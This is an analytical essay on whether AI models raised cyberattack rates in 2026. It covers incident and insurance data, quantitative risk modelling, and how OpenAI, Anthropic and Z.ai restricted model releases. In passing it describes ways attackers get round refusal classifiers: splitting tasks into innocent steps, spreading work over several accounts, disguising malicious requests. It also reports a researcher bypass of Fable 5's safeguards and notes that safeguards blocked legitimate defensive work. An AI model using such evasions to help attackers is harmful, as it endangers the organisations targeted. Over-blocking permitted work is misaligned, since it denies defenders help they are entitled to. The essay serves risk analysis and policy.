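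Rapid7's vice-president, Christiaan Beek, drew a similar conclusion and was wary of the claim that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. But severe cases are rare, so a level count is only limited evidence that their underlying rate stayed the same. With 50 critical cases in each month, the 95% interval for the true change runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a half. Critical attacks could therefore have become 41% more frequent, like the rest, while random variation kept the count level.

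Sophos, by contrast, handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23 per cent more hours, so each case apparently took more work. The intrusions may have been more serious, or customers may have asked for more thorough checks. Overall, the survey is good evidence that break-ins became more frequent in October, but it is weak evidence on whether severe ones did.

### Insurers' records and the cost of a breach

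Insurers pay for losses, so their records measure harm more directly than a count of cases does. Insurers also cover different customers, and their figures can conflict. *Cyber insurance claims stabilise, but challenges becoming more sophisticated* (IT-Online, 2025) reports that Allianz Commercial received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, while the severity of claims fell by more than half. Allianz attributed the fall to large companies' spending on detection and response. It estimated that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that defenders contain early.

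A few months later, the insurer Beazley described claims as more numerous and more expensive, according to PYMNTS's *Insurer Beazley Responds to Unsustainable Rates in the Cyber Market* (2025). Both accounts may be right, since Allianz's figures cover large companies and Allianz noted that attackers were turning to smaller firms with weaker defences.

Total payouts can also rise because more companies buy insurance. British insurers had £197 million of cyber claims from businesses in 2024, which PYMNTS reports was 230 per cent more than in 2023. Businesses took out 17 per cent more policies, so claims per policy still rose by about 180 per cent. The price of insurance is a worse measure than payouts. Premiums began falling in early 2024, despite the rise in claims, because insurers were competing for a limited number of customers.

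The most useful insurance figures so far for autumn 2026 come from the broker Marsh. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026). If the incidents were independent, the 95% interval for the true ratio is about 1.6 to 3.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But they may not be independent, since one attack on a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. Claims also vary with the season (Allianz expects more of them towards the end of the year), which makes May and October hard to compare. The figures don't include loss amounts, so it is unclear whether losses also doubled.

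IT-Online's *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m* (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches in IBM's annual study of breach costs were "AI-enabled", 56 per cent more than the year before. These cost about $6 million each, against $4.99 million for the average breach, but the difference may have little to do with AI. Most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure sectors, with financial services and energy the most affected, and a breach in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. If attackers use AI mainly against companies where any breach is expensive, AI-enabled breaches will cost more even if AI makes no difference to the damage. A fairer estimate of what AI adds to losses would compare breaches with and without AI in the same sector and at companies of similar size.

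### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous largest theft of this kind was $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The Binance theft equals 38 per cent of the $16.6 billion that the research company GlobalData expects insurers worldwide to collect in cyber premiums in 2026. One theft of this size can dominate a year's total, so a rise in total losses is very weak evidence of a general trend.

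Even the size of the loss depends on how loss is defined. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion within days, which leaves about $3.45 billion. It also promised to cover its customers' losses.

Nobody has publicly established that the thieves used an AI model in the Binance theft, though news coverage often lists it among the AI-driven attacks of October. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published the day after the theft, found no evidence that they did. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance's preliminary report describes two ways AI tools were involved. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. In September, the attackers infected another employee's computer through a fake job interview, and on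 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices.

The victim's AI tool was therefore part of the attack route, but that is different from the attackers using a model to find flaws or write malware. *Cyber Heist* quotes the analytics firm Chainalysis, which inferred from thousands of rapid transactions that the thieves had automated their laundering, something ordinary scripts can do. The FBI blames North Korean state hackers, who had stolen on a large scale before and might have managed this theft without AI. A tally of "losses from AI-enabled attacks" would grow by $6.3 billion or not at all, depending on how its compiler classified the theft.

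### How much of the rise AI explains

Even a perfect count of attacks would not show how many of them AI had caused. According to techUK, the NCSC has seen no AI use that enabled a new class of attack, so investigators cannot identify AI-assisted cases by the type of attack. Victims often cannot tell either. The Spokesman-Review's *Cybersecurity bosses are growing increasingly worried about AI attacks and misuse* reports that nearly a quarter of about 110 security chiefs told the venture fund Team8 that AI-powered attacks had hit their companies in the past year. Team8 thinks the true number is higher because such attacks are hard to distinguish from human ones.

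The choice of baseline also matters, because October 2025 was already a bad month. The security company Check Point counted 801 publicly reported ransomware incidents, 48 per cent more than a year earlier, although attempted attacks per organisation had risen by only 5 per cent, according to IT-Online's *Ransomware, GenAI drive surge in cyberthreats* (2025). Because an increase of that size happened before any of the 2026 models existed, the size of the 2026 increase is not in itself evidence that those models caused it. Cisco's doubling against its own 2026 average fits a sudden effect of new tools in September better than Rapid7's increase does, which Beek described as "a year-long climb in volume".

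The publicity in October about ARTEX and the PHP flaws may also have raised the counts by prompting more companies to check their systems and call for help.

Many of the organisations supplying the figures benefit when people worry about cyberattacks. Response firms sell investigations, Marsh sells insurance, IBM sells security software and Team8 invests in security companies. This is a reason to discount their explanations more than their counts. For example, Marsh's Meredith Schnur said that "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents, but gave no number or method. Sophos and Huntress also sell security but reported no increase in cases, so not every firm with a commercial interest produced a dramatic figure. However, these two firms may also want to show that their own customers are safe.

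When response teams are full, their case counts understate the rise in attacks because they have to turn victims away. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Counts of requests for help may overstate the rise, because a rejected victim calls another firm. Suppose 100 victims each call one firm in a normal month. If half of them are rejected and have to call two more firms each, the industry receives 200 requests from the same 100 victims.

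Attacks also come to light long after they begin. Attackers compromised the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July 2026, and Daily Dot (2026) describes people discussing the attack in October as part of "Black October". The Binance campaign began in June. Counting attacks by discovery date adds earlier intrusions to October's total. Some intrusions that began in October will not appear in any figures until 2027.

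Despite these problems, it is very likely that intrusions increased and that AI contributed. Firms with different customers reported the rise, as did Marsh's clients, and the NCSC saw AI agents in incidents it handled. The published figures do not show whether AI accounts for a tenth of the increase or most of it.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect of AI

A better estimate would compare attacks that AI agents carry out well with attacks in which they help little. In an invented example, an insurer sees intrusions through exposed passwords and badly configured systems rise from 400 in one year to 700 in the next, while losses through stolen laptops and dishonest employees rise from 600 to 660. If better detection and more reporting affect both groups equally, the first group would also have risen by 10 per cent without AI, to 440, and the other 260 cases are the estimated effect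 of AI. The estimate would be too low if AI also helped dishonest employees, and too high if something else, such as a new criminal market for stolen passwords, increased only the first group.

Comparing companies that install security updates quickly with those that install them slowly would test a narrower claim, that AI shortens the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers exploit it. If it does, break-ins should rise more among the slow companies. Slow companies probably have other weaknesses too, so the change in the difference between the two groups' break-in rates is more informative than the difference itself. Even if that difference stayed the same, AI could still be increasing break-ins, because updates do not fix the weaknesses that the agent frameworks mostly exploited.

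Comparing attacks before and after a model's release is a weak test, because developers release strong models so often that almost any jump in attacks will follow one. Researchers would need to name the model, the type of attack and the expected delay before looking at the data, and date each case by the first intrusion. A temporary withdrawal would be a better test, because other causes seldom stop and restart on the same days. ITPro mentions that access to Fable 5 and Mythos was suspended for about three weeks in the summer over the risk of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). A dip in attacks during those weeks would have been more informative than the absence of one, because attackers could switch to other models and three weeks is short compared with the usual delay in discovery.

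Insurers are well placed to make these comparisons because they know how many companies they cover, ask about security before selling a policy, and learn what each claim costs. To separate a change in attacks from a change in customers, they would have to define severe cases in advance, follow the same companies throughout, and publish the number of claims per company.

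## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate

Counts of attacks and losses arrive months after a model's release, so anyone who has to judge the model sooner must forecast its impact from test results, older statistics and guesses about what attackers will do. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and outside collaborators published one of the first systematic methods for turning such evidence into a risk estimate in dollars. Murray and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, and their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains the reasoning behind it. Their results describe the AI of autumn 2025 and are now out of date, but people still debate whether the method works.

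### From a benchmark score to expected harm

The modellers start by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method of attack. They cut the 560 possible combinations to nine by favouring attacks that have been common and dropping unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make almost no difference. The attackers in these nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's payments by email to a leading state that steals weapons designs.

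The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, says that threat modelling typically starts from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Choosing scenarios this way would give fewer everyday frauds and more disasters, and probably a different total. The guide also advises developers to state what an attack requires and how skilled the attacker is, so that readers can see what an estimate leaves out.

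Next, the modellers estimated the yearly harm from each scenario without AI. They mostly used statistics from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To check that reviewers did not simply approve what they saw, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, though planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

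Any rule that refers to a percentage increase in cybercrime depends on the baseline. A 10 per cent increase adds $10 billion a year if cybercrime costs $100 billion, and $100 billion if it costs $1 trillion. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the research centre GovAI, points out that companies and governments have not settled how large an increase should trigger action.

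The hardest step is to link benchmark results to the factors that determine harm. The modellers used Cybench, the set of 40 puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves it but usually fails at harder ones. They then asked, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could build a particular kind of malware.

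For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. One scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get an expected yearly harm. Thousands of repetitions give a distribution that supports statements such as "a 90 per cent chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". The spread shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, not how much harm varies from year to year.

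### Human experts and simulated ones

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one of nine scenarios, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized firms through an application exposed to the internet and demands a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented security experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

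In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower than the humans'. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three quantities are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human estimates implied an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated estimates did. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low, but nobody knows the true values.

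In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. Amateur email fraud showed the largest proportional increase. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The modellers had already excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the share of scenarios showing an increase would probably have been lower without that selection.

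In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, which was that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. In an invented example, the baseline loss per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $10 million. The modellers estimate the average by adding the two extremes to four times the best guess and dividing by six, which gives $2.4 million. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of $1.2 million and a range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the average falls to $1.2 million. The estimated harm halves even though the best guess rises by a fifth. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI ever hindered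 attackers.

"Current" AI in these results meant a model that solved 55 per cent of Cybench and one that solved 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The best Cybench score was already much higher when the papers appeared. The hypothetical AI that solves everything is probably a better guide to late 2026, but the human experts were least sure of their estimates for it.

### Whether attackers would use the model

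The nine scenarios assume that every attacker makes full use of AI and no safeguards get in the way. Earlier in 2025, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda had argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability poses little risk if attackers have no reason to adopt it. They proposed judging adoption by whether the AI makes attacks cheaper, lets one attacker handle many victims at once, needs little expertise, and gets past existing defences. They judged potential impact by who would adopt the AI, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

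Phishing was Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that had less effect than expected. Language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited these attackers.

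This conflicts with Murray and colleagues' estimate of a large increase in email fraud, which was based partly on their simulated experts' view that AI would help to write personalised emails. The counts are better evidence about the number of attacks in 2023 than a simulated expert's opinion. But they don't measure how much harm each attack did, and better emails could deceive more people without any increase in the number of attacks.

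Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worked through a full case in which an attacker asks a chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 requests that resembled ordinary questions from a programmer or system administrator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of them. When the requests stated the malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64 and 81 per cent. The models answered 33 to 55 per cent of the disguised requests correctly.

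Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate because the help sped up known methods only modestly and was of little use to people who could not already carry out an attack. Compliance alone might have suggested a serious danger. They said they would be more worried by an open-weight model without safety training that answered far more accurately, or by software that automated the later steps of a ransomware attack.

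The test was small and relied partly on matching answers against expected phrases, and it provides little evidence about 2026 models. The framework is still useful, and I expect that applying it now would produce a different result.

The agent frameworks the NCSC described in November 2026 meet the first three tests for adoption, but they are noisy, so they do less well on getting past defences.

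Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that testers should track all capabilities as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will adopt. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities. The objection and the reply both seem right. A "moderate" rating from early 2025 was reasonable, but it should have had an expiry date.

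### A worked estimate

A rating such as "moderate" cannot be compared with the cost of a precaution. One way to get a number is to treat adoption as uncertainty about how many attacks people will attempt. In the following invented example, 500 criminal groups each make four serious attempts a year, 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million:

500 × 4 × 10% × $2 million = $400 million a year

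Suppose a new model raises attempts by half, to six per group, and the chance of success to 13 per cent. Expected harm rises to $780 million, so the model's estimated impact is $380 million a year. But nobody knows how much the model would change attempts or the chance of success. If attempts could stay level or as much as triple, and the chance of success could be anywhere from 10 to 20 per cent, the estimated impact ranges from zero to $2 billion a year.

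| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2,000 | 10% | $400 million |
| Single guess | 3,000 | 13% | $780 million |
| Lowest values | 2,000 | 10% | $400 million |
| Highest values | 6,000 | 20% | $2.4 billion |

The extremes occur only if both factors are at their limits. If every value within each range is equally likely and the factors are independent, 90 per cent of draws in a Monte Carlo simulation fall between about $590 million and $2 billion, with an average of $1.2 billion. About 82 per cent of draws exceed the single guess of $780 million, even though that guess looked reasonable on its own.

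Better information about attackers would reduce the uncertainty more than better testing of the model, because the number of attempts contributes most of the spread. If a perfect capability test fixed the chance of success at 15 per cent, harm could still lie between $600 million and $1.8 billion, a threefold range. If perfect intelligence about attackers showed instead that attempts would double, harm could lie between $800 million and $1.6 billion, a twofold range.

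This result depends on giving attempts the wider range, which has some support because the nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. However, the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts had reasoned that more attempts would attract more police attention and require infrastructure that attackers lacked. That reasoning is probably weaker now that agents run cheaply at scale.

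The example also assumes that all 500 groups get unrestricted use of the model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, though they left this factor out because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time. If only 40 per cent of the groups got past them and the rest carried on as before, the model would add $152 million rather than $380 million.

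### Adding the defenders

The estimate so far leaves out defenders, who can use the same model to lower the chance of success. In the example, if attempts rise by half, the chance of success must drop below 6.7 per cent for harm to fall below the original $400 million.

Suppose attackers are ahead of defenders in using the new model for the first six months, and harm runs at $780 million a year. Defenders then catch up, and the share of attempts that succeed falls to 6 per cent, though the number of attempts stays high. Harm falls to $360 million a year, $40 million less than without the model. But the first six months added $190 million of harm, which would take another four and three quarter years of savings to offset. If the success rate fell to 4 per cent instead, the savings would be $160 million a year and offset the early losses in about 14 months.

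In both cases, the model would therefore appear harmful in a one-year assessment and beneficial in a ten-year one. Neither assessment is wrong, but the people harmed in the first six months may not be those who benefit later. Savings several years away are also less certain, because newer models will have changed attack and defence by then.

Murray and colleagues did not model the defenders' response because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. That is plausible when everyone gets a model on the same day, but Project Glasswing gave Mythos to defenders first. The 271 flaws Mozilla found suggest that a head start can help defenders a lot if they use it. Finding a flaw lowers an attack's chance of success only after the maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. An estimate should also apply this reduction only to attacks that rely on software flaws, not to those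 that use stolen passwords or badly configured systems.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that multiplying guesses produces false precision, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They defend giving numbers because experts can use them to see where they disagree, and because a numerical prediction can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "a significant increase" is compatible with almost any outcome. These are good reasons to publish ranges together with the assumptions behind them, but they do little to justify publishing the $780 million figure alone.

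A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the project, doubted that breaking the problem into steps helps. The commenter guessed that experts would do better if someone described the AI model to them and asked directly about the yearly risk. The companion paper partly concedes this. Small questions are easier to answer and show which step affects the result most, but a list of steps will miss some routes that an expert would include in an overall judgement. One could ask experts for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large difference between them.

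The factors may also depend on each other, since attackers will make more attempts if more attempts succeed. The modellers preserve some of these links by asking for each step's probability on the assumption that the previous step succeeded, and by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. They acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. In the invented example, if attempts and success always rose together, the average would rise only from $1.2 billion to $1.27 billion, but the 90 per cent range would widen to between $460 million and $2.3 billion. Ignoring dependence in this example would therefore understate the chance of the worst outcomes.

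Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because experts who think about a typical attack can easily leave them out. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs $20 billion, and a new model raises that chance to 3 per cent. Expected harm rises by $400 million a year, more than the $380 million from the ordinary attacks in the example. Yet no such attack would happen in 97 years out of 100, and the loss figures for those years would not reflect the added risk.

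The modellers agree that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling them separately. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, did so for worms, malicious programs that spread between machines by themselves. In a pilot survey, they asked security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite exploits. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if that capability were widely available. This estimate is conditional and comes from a small survey, but it shows that a model's largest expected harm may come from an event that no yearly count would include.

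The experts' agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because they all reasoned from the same two benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people), for example, although several scenarios depend on it. If testers failed to bring out the AI's full ability, every estimate would be too low, and adding experts would not help. The companion paper acknowledges that this error could outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation. The modellers used the group discussion and repeated estimates to try to limit personal bias, but these cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty, and those whose estimates were furthest from the group's did not always give wider ranges. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

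Only comparison with events can show whether the estimates are accurate. The modellers propose publishing predictions before human uplift trials, which would test whether they can predict a measured effect from benchmark scores. Security firms could check another of their predictions, that once AI can solve everything in BountyBench, each ransomware group of the kind they modelled should carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt files. Even if such attacks increased, it would be hard to tell which AI model was responsible, so the modellers advise anyone trying to identify it to record the best open and closed models available at each date.

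## Deciding whether to restrict access under uncertainty

A developer has to decide how to release a model long before anyone can check a risk estimate against what actually happens. It can release the model to everyone, release it but have it refuse some requests, check users' identities, give it to selected defenders first, delay it, or withhold it. These options differ in which attackers they hinder and how they limit defenders.

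### What each option does

| Option | Novices | Criminal groups | States | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, no safeguards | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle | Everyone can use the model |
| General release with refusals | Mostly stopped | Slowed | Slowed a little | Some legitimate work gets blocked |
| Identity checks | Mostly shut out | Need a false or borrowed identity | Can use front companies or insiders | Open to anyone who can pass |
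| Staged access | Shut out | Shut out unless access leaks | May get in by theft or through insiders | A chosen group gets a head start |
| Delay | Shut out for now | Shut out for now | May steal the model | Gain only if they use the time |
| No release | Shut out | Shut out | May steal the model | Get nothing |

These are rough judgements about a closed model. With an open-weight model, only delaying or withholding the release has much effect, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals.

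Developers usually back up refusals with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker can get around classifiers by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Even at Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's classifiers might block an answer even when the model does not refuse. Still, how quickly a developer notices repeated attempts may matter as much as the refusal rate.

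Identity checks address a different weakness of refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing the code or from someone planning to break in. The wording is the same in both cases, so the AI developer needs to know something about who is asking. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can forge credentials, change employers or abuse their access from inside a legitimate organisation. Intelligence services are probably better at getting around identity checks in these ways than criminal gangs are.

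A model carries some risk even if nobody outside the company can use it. Keeping OpenAI's models from the public would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it began during a test.

### Why cyber thresholds are hard to set

Many large developers have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a written threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer could base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on an estimate of risk, which is closer to what matters but hard to make reliably. Most developers use capability as a compromise. A model typically reaches their cyber thresholds if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

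The decision to restrict access depends heavily on terms that developers do not define in the same way, such as how much help is "significant" and how secure a "hardened" target must be. Developers also have to weigh the benefit to defenders. Most frameworks do not discuss help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most damage.

The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count the combined effect of slightly helping many novices, or only a large benefit to one attacker. The agent frameworks of autumn 2026 make this a practical problem, because attackers using old methods on more systems can do much more harm without any single model crossing a threshold written for spectacular attacks.

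The thresholds also differ in whether they measure capability or uplift. In January 2026, Amazon's threshold counted only help beyond what publicly available research and tools offer, so a model could fall below it because someone else published an equally good one. OpenAI's definitions don't make this comparison, so a model that meets its highest threshold would still meet it if rival models could do the same. A capability threshold is easier to test, and it prevents a race between developers from weakening the standard. However, it can also keep a restriction in place after the restriction has stopped preventing anything.

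### OpenAI: from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill and considered a model below High if it fell short on any of them. Passing all three could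 not prove that a model was High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards for that level.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe, which is sensible when the tests are easier than real attacks. It also means that small differences near the cutoff can change a model's label. OpenAI said the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three successes, which chance could easily produce. If this benchmark decided the label, that small gap was enough to change it.

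Once models pass such tests easily, "cannot rule out" will apply to nearly every new model. OpenAI has since classed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. The High label is still useful for triggering safeguards, but people can no longer use it to tell which of these models is more dangerous.

On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Before any release, OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and monitored the model for risky actions during training, testing and other use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the need for stronger safeguards throughout training to this uncertainty and to the Hugging Face break-in.

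On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's definition requires working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets. The evidence it published that day included exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, plus two zero-days that Astra found during a benchmark. These results are impressive, but they don't obviously cover "many" systems, and Astra failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have read its own definition cautiously. Caution seems right here, because the harm to other people from treating a model as Critical too late could be much greater than the loss of some weeks and some sales from doing so too early.

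Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "Critical" can be released once stronger safeguards are in place, and OpenAI judged that Astra's were good enough. It planned a general release with refusals and monitoring, and gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before expanding access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The release therefore depended on OpenAI's own judgements about what Astra could do and how well the safeguards worked. An outsider who wants to assess the decision needs evidence on both.

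According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users could review a flagged action and continue, but for customers who had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop.

### Anthropic: withholding Mythos Preview, then releasing Fable 5

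Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview without invoking a threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written commitments on dangerous capabilities. Relying on judgement allows a company to act on a danger its policy did not foresee. But it leaves outsiders with no rule to check the decision against and little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next time.

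Anthropic said it would reconsider restricting access if it had safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release. One week later, it publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, released only to trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic accepted that this would also happen to some legitimate security work.

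Anthropic later said that it had doubled the staff working on this problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. Alternatively, Anthropic may have accepted weaker safeguards than it had described. Which of these happened affects how far the release should be trusted.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, fearing that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American defenders. Developers therefore need a system for verifying users' identities in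 place before they have to restrict access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no uplift. The government could still reply that a bypass is evidence about the safeguards as well as the particular flaws, and that someone who finds a harmless bypass may find a harmful one next. That is a reason to test further, but a weak reason for a complete ban unless the tests find a harmful one.

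*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Its new classifier blocked the reported bypass technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to score such bypasses. The draft scores bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Such a score would have made the June dispute between the government and Anthropic more specific.

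### Z.ai: a two-week delay

Z.ai could not copy either company's approach for long, because it planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. In August it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

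Two weeks is enough time for partners to run many searches, but rarely enough for software makers to confirm and fix the flaws they find and for users to install the fixes. Z.ai said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Testing during the delay could also have revealed a reason not to publish. But Z.ai had announced the delay's length in advance, and as far as is publicly known, it had not said what test result would lead it to wait longer. A delay with such a condition would be a much stronger precaution.

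Open-weight models also help defenders when closed models refuse their requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in to its own systems, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests to study the attack, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

### A break-even rule

These decisions are easier to compare with a simple rule. Restrict access if

p × H × r > C

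where p is the chance that the model would lead to large harm without the restriction, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that the restriction prevents, and C is what the restriction costs, including lost sales and defensive work that people cannot do.

In a hypothetical case where H is $10 billion, r is 0.4 and C is $0.5 billion, the restriction is worth its cost if p exceeds 0.5 ÷ (10 × 0.4), or 12.5 per cent. If rivals catch up sooner and r falls to 0.15, the break-even value of p rises to 33 per cent, even though the model is just as dangerous.

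The two values of r could come from different estimates of when attackers will get an equivalent model. Suppose the restriction stops 80 per cent of harmful use while it lasts, and that the harm would otherwise be spread evenly over a year. If attackers get an equivalent model after six months, the restriction prevents 80 per cent of half the harm, so r is 0.4. If they get one after a little over two months, r is about 0.15. Two people who agree that the chance of large harm is 20 per cent can therefore still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

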